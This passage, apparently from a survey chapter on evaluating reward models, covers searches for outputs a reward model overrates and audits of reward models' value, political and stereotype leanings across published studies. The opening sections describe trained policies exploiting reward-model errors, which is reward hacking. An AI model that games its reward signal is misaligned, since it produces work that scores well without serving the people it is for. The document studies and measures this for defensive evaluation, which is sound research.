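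The strongest evidence comes from retraining the reward model on the overrated outputs that the search found. Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 of these outputs to its training data as rejected responses. Policies trained in the ordinary way on the retrained model stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained on the original. Adding mismatched responses from other prompts also helped, but less. The outputs found by the search must therefore have something in common with the errors that policies exploit in ordinary training.

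### When a search finds nothing

If people judge the winners of 300 separate best-of-100 selections and find no bad ones, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such selections are bad, for the same policy and the same kind of prompts. This is weak evidence about best-of-10,000 selections, and even weaker evidence about a policy that training has changed.

A directed search that finds no overrated outputs may simply have been too weak. Bukharin and colleagues tried rewriting responses in five unusual styles, with 50 attempts for each of 128 prompts, and never found a rewrite that their reward model overrated. Their trained policy produced overrated responses to every test prompt. The rewriting result alone would have supported the claim that style rewrites rarely work, but not the claim that the reward model was robust.

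Even a strong search can miss errors. After two rounds of repair, the trained policy could no longer find any, but the errors it had found weren't very diverse. It also looked only for responses that the second reward model scored low, so it couldn't find errors that both models made. Pathmanathan and Huang likewise don't claim that their repaired reward model is robust to every rewording.

An evaluator can make a null result more informative by testing the search on planted faults, much as the Mirage reward was used to test distance measures. For a language model, the evaluator could train ten copies of the reward model, each overrating a different kind of bad response, and run the search on all of them. If the search finds nine of the ten faults, then finding nothing in the real model is fairly good evidence that it has no similar fault that is equally easy to reach, but if the search finds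 only two, a null result is very weak evidence.

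## Auditing the values and political leanings in a reward model

A reward model can favour one side of a contested issue, such as taxation, or give lower scores to text that mentions a particular group. Accuracy tests rarely show this, because each item has a right answer. Searches for overrated outputs look instead for responses that nearly everyone would call bad. An audit of values measures which way the scores lean, and people then have to decide whether that is acceptable.

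### How to run an audit

The evaluator first chooses items to compare, such as words for different values, statements from opposing political sides, or sentences that differ only in the group they mention. The evaluator then writes several prompts that ask the same question in different words, and a few that ask the opposite question. After scoring every item under every prompt, the evaluator converts the scores to ranks within each prompt, because preference comparisons do not determine the offset between prompts. A difference between two groups of items is convincing if it keeps its direction under each rewording and reverses under the opposite question.

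The opposite question matters because a low score can have two meanings. In these invented scores, each prompt's average is zero:

| Reply | "What is the best thing ever?" | "What is the worst thing ever?" |
|---|---|---|
| Love | 3 | −2 |
| Cruelty | −2 | 3 |
| Name of a religious group | −3 | −3 |

The reward model treats love as good and cruelty as bad. The group's name gets a low score as an answer to both questions, so the model is penalising any mention of the group rather than rating the group as bad. This could still do harm, because a policy trained on these scores might stop mentioning the group.

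### Scoring every one-word reply

An evaluator who chooses which words to score may miss interesting ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, avoided this by scoring every token in a reward model's vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. They tested ten models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, that ranked high on the original RewardBench.

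The models differed widely, even when they came from the same developer. One developer's Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "love", while its Llama-based model gave them to "freedom". The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model mostly to fragments of code. Both also scored some ordinary words for minority groups near the bottom.

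Christian and colleagues compared the reward models with human rankings from EloEverything, a website that shows visitors pairs of things, people or ideas and asks which they rank higher. It had 1.8 million votes on about 7,500 items. The average Kendall correlation between two reward models was 0.55, so they put a random pair of items in the same order about 78% of the time. The average correlation between a reward model and the visitors' ranking was 0.29, or about 65% of pairs in the same order.

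Some disagreement is unsurprising, because the visitors weren't a representative sample and also saw pictures, but a few gaps are very large. Visitors ranked "Black people" about 203rd, while the models' average rank was 6,591st. "Human sexual activity" fell from 45th to 5,913th. Christian and colleagues suspect that training for harmlessness is responsible, because the names of groups appear disproportionately in the responses that annotators reject. Consistent with this, when they searched for the two- and three-token replies that one model scored lowest, "Jews" appeared in the results for the prompts about both the greatest and the worst thing ever, like the group name in the invented table. They couldn't confirm the explanation because they couldn't check the training data.

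Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After controlling for how positive each word was, this effect was significant in two of the ten models for "best", five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". Word lists in an audit should therefore be matched for frequency, because a difference in frequency may otherwise look like a difference in values.

### How values differ by base model

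In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. They used ten reward models from a leaderboard, six built on Llama and four on Gemma, and two word lists that psychologists had validated. One list covers *agency*, meaning individual achievement ("success", "skills"), and *communion*, meaning relationships ("friends", "love"). Half of the 54 prompts were about the best thing and half were about the worst.

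Under the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked agency words higher and communion words lower than the Gemma-based models did. Both differences reversed under the negative prompts, which is good evidence that they concern values. The differences were moderate, at about 0.4 standard deviations. The top ten replies of the Llama-based models still included more communion words than agency words, with averages of 3.7 and 2.3, compared with 5 and 0 for the Gemma-based models.

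The other list covers authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity. Word rankings in all five categories differed by base model under positive prompts, but only the difference for care clearly reversed under negative ones. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same family ranked the words higher under both kinds of prompt, so those results may show which words a family of models scores highly in general rather than which it scores as good.

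The leaderboard comparison can't separate the base model from size, since three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters and no Llama-based one had more than 8 billion. Christian and colleagues therefore looked at the base models directly. They borrowed the idea behind direct preference optimisation, that the log ratio of two models' probabilities acts as a reward. If p is a word's probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama, they computed

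½(p + q) · (log q − log p)

Weighting the log ratio by ½(p + q), the word's average probability under the two models, gives almost no score to words that neither model is likely to write. A word whose probability rises from 0.1 to 0.5 scores 0.48, while one that rises from a trillionth to a billionth scores almost zero despite its larger log ratio. "Freedom" scored above "love" in all 21 pairings of a Llama model with a Gemma model, with models ranging from 1 to 70 billion parameters. These models were instruction-tuned, so Meta's and Google's tuning might have caused the difference. However, one pair of purely pretrained models showed the same split between agency and communion words.

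Christian and colleagues then trained reward models from a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same data with the same settings. On 77,000 comparisons from Skywork, the gap between the two was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training and then persisted. On subsets of a different collection, the gap shrank with more data, but shrinking it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons. A reward model built on Qwen2.5 favoured communion even more than Gemma did, and its gap with the other two did not close even on the largest subset.

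A likely reason for the gap is that few comparisons between chatbot answers bear on whether love matters more than freedom, so the base model's tendencies still determine the reward model's scores on such questions. The experiments may overstate how long the gap lasts because they used low-rank adaptation, which trains only a small set of added weights. Full training might change the base model's tendencies faster.

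### Truthfulness and political leaning

Political leaning is harder to explain. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. Three public reward models gave the left-leaning statements higher scores on average. Human preferences had shaped those models and could have caused the lean, so the researchers also trained reward models only to score true statements above false ones. They used four datasets of facts and three sizes of Pythia, a family of language models with public pretraining data. The left-leaning statements still scored higher in 11 of the 12 combinations, and the lean usually grew with model size.

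Fulay and colleagues tried to rule out two explanations for the reward models' left lean. The first was that the datasets might contain political claims. A search found such claims in about 2% of one dataset and under 1% of the others, and the lean remained after they removed these items. The second was that false statements might share some wording with right-leaning ones, such as more negations. To test this, they trained a simple classifier on phrases of up to three words. It showed a similar lean on the dataset of facts written by language models, but its results had no clear relation to the reward models' lean on the other three datasets.

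The results by topic don't fit very well with the idea that the truth itself favours the left. The table adds each topic's coefficient in the regression to the general coefficient. Negative numbers mean that left-leaning statements score higher, and the two columns use different scales.

| Topic | Public reward models | Trained on facts |
|---|---|---|
| Climate change | −1.37 | −0.07 |
| Labour unions | −0.67 | −0.23 |
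| Death penalty | −0.48 | +0.15 |
| Taxation | +0.13 | +0.03 |

The reward models trained on facts lean furthest left on labour unions, where the dispute is largely about values. If scientific facts caused the lean, it should be strongest on climate change.

The statements themselves may be part of the cause. In one published pair, the left-leaning statement is that investing in clean energy will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market and waste money. A reward model that rewarded an optimistic tone would lean left on this pair. The phrase classifier couldn't detect such a preference if Pythia had acquired it in pretraining, because the classifier learned only from the datasets of facts. The results on agency and communion make inheritance from the base model plausible, but those experiments didn't test political statements. A useful control would be to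 train the same models to prefer falsehoods, because if they still leaned left, learning the truth couldn't be the reason.

No published study seems to have replicated the truthfulness result. Audits of language models often find a similar lean but can't confirm its cause. *IssueBench* (2025), which uses realistic requests for help with writing, found that every model it tested leaned towards the views of Democratic voters on 20 issues, but says its results can't determine why.

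### Stereotypes and benchmark rank

Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests of everyday morality, described earlier, were part of a wider audit that examined five reward models closely. The audit used StereoSet, which pairs a stereotypical and an anti-stereotypical continuation of the same text, and WinoGender, which contains sentences about people at work that differ only in a pronoun. This table converts the audit's results to percentages, where 50% means no lean.

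| Reward model | RewardBench score | Chose the anti-stereotype | Chose "she" over "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-70B | 95.0 | 47% | 47% |
| Skywork 8B | 92.8 | 49% | 27% |
| ArmoRM 8B | 90.5 | 46% | 51% |
| InternLM2 7B | 87.6 | 59% | 60% |
| Eurus 7B | 83.2 | 45% | 65% |

Skywork's near-neutral 49% is an average of opposite leanings. The model chose the anti-stereotype in 57% of pairs about race and 60% about religion, but only 42% about professions and 36% about gender. ArmoRM had almost no lean on WinoGender but preferred gender stereotypes on StereoSet more than any of the other four models. An evaluator who ran only one of these tests could have misjudged either model.

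Rewording the prompt changed some results substantially. InternLM2 scored an irrelevant sentence above a stereotypical but coherent one in 56% of pairs, which seemed to show a strong bias against stereotypes. When the prompt explicitly asked for a continuation, that share fell to 13%, and its share of anti-stereotypical choices fell from 59% to 45%. Skywork's preference for "he" was smaller after a similar change but did not disappear.

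Across 24 models, the RewardBench score had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accuracy on questions about safety, ethics and moral norms that had labelled answers. It correlated less with avoiding stereotypes about race (0.56) and religion (0.52), and not at all with the size of the gender lean on WinoGender (−0.09). The correlations for race and religion disappeared among models from the same base family. A high RewardBench rank therefore isn't evidence that a reward model avoids stereotypes, and the choice of base model again seems to matter more.

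### Comparing scores with population surveys

Surveys offer a way to ask whose opinions a reward model shares. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven reward models 493 questions from Pew Research surveys of Americans and scored every answer option. The exponential of each score, divided by the total for the question, gives a share for each option, which Elle compared with the shares in 60 population groups. For a question with N ordered options, the agreement is

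1 − W / (N − 1)

where W is the average number of steps along the answer scale that responses would have to move to turn one set of shares into the other.

Overall agreement with the groups depended mostly on which reward model was used. The ranking of groups by agreement varied less, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 between models. Agreement was highest with people from the American South and people with less formal education, and lower with groups at the political extremes. Describing a target group in the prompt hardly changed the results, and usually reduced agreement with that group slightly.

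These results seem to conflict with the left lean that Fulay and colleagues measured, especially since both studies tested UltraRM and a DeBERTa model from OpenAssistant. The agreement formula may explain part of the conflict. Suppose a reward model scores four options equally, giving each a 25% share. Its agreement is 0.83 with a group that answers 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, but 0.63 with one that answers 70%, 20%, 10% and 0%. All models whose scores are close together will therefore seem to agree with whichever groups are most divided. Multiplying all the scores by ten would change the agreement without changing how the model ranks the options. An evaluator should calculate a baseline agreement for a model that scores all options equally, and check whether the order of the groups stays the same when the scores are rescaled.

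### What would count as unbiased

A common standard is that matched statements from opposing sides should score equally. This is reasonable for disputes about values, but if one statement rests on a false claim, requiring equal scores would penalise a reward model for favouring the accurate one. Auditors can reduce this problem by separating factual claims from value judgements and applying the standard only to the value judgements, though people will disagree about how to classify some statements.

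Another standard is to match the opinions of a population, but it is difficult to choose which one. *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) found that preference training and similar methods moved language models towards American opinion relative to opinion in Jordan, China and Nigeria. This shift would look like an improvement if measured against a survey of Americans. Matching a majority can also mean matching its prejudices. Defenders can answer that naming the population at least makes the choice visible. One score can serve several groups if they rank the options alike, and *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) suggests this is common. It estimated separate rewards for different groups from survey answers, and the Borda ranking usually matched the ranking by average reward.

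*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues instead that an aligned model can't avoid leaning left. If so, calling the lean a defect would mean objecting to alignment itself. The evidence for a general left lean is fairly strong, but inevitability is a much stronger claim. *Beyond Partisan Leaning* (2024) classed 12 of 41 language models as centre-right on highly polarised issues. The reward models trained on facts also leaned right on the death penalty.

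Developers might also want a reward model to score a balanced answer above either side's statement. Most audits don't include a balanced answer among the options, so they can't test for this. An evaluator can add one to each pair of statements and report how often the model scores it highest.

### From short replies to full responses

Reward models learn from complete answers, so a single word or a bare political statement is an unusual input. The argument for using short replies is that an evaluator can test all of them, and that a lean that appears across dozens of prompts and several model sizes is unlikely to be an accident of one input. In the 2025 study, Christian and colleagues also searched one model for high-scoring replies of up to about 20 tokens, and "love" appeared again. But many of these replies were ungrammatical, and others were statements that the question was subjective.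 So a model might score "freedom" above "love" and still give a higher score to a full answer that endorses neither.

No study seems to have measured how well a reward model's leanings on short replies predict its leanings on full responses. An evaluator could test this by writing matched full responses that favour each side, measuring many reward models' leanings on both the short replies and the full responses, and correlating the two. With ten models, only a correlation above about 0.63 would be statistically significant.

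### Whether the policy acquires the lean

A small lean could matter in training. The reward models that Fulay and colleagues trained on facts had a general left lean of 0.05 points. With β = 0.05, that could multiply a response's odds by up to 2.7, but only if the models leaned as much when scoring full responses.

Finished language models give only indirect evidence about reward models. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) found that conversational models gave more left-leaning policy recommendations than base models did, so something after pretraining probably increases the lean. The cause could be the reward model or the example answers that developers use for fine-tuning. Another problem with auditing finished models is that their answers can depend on who seems to be asking. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), six models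 leaned left by default but shifted right when the user appeared to be a conservative Republican.

The policy may also have the same lean before training begins. If the reward model starts from the policy's base model, as Malik and colleagues advise, the two will tend to share values, so the reward model is less likely to correct the policy's lean.

A direct test would be to train copies of one policy on two reward models that differ mainly in their lean, such as the Llama-based and Gemma-based pair trained on identical data. The evaluator would give both policies the same open-ended questions, with several descriptions of the user, and have judges rate the answers without knowing which policy wrote them. The judges should also rate the original policy's answers, to show whether training made the policies' leanings diverge or only preserved a lean they already had.
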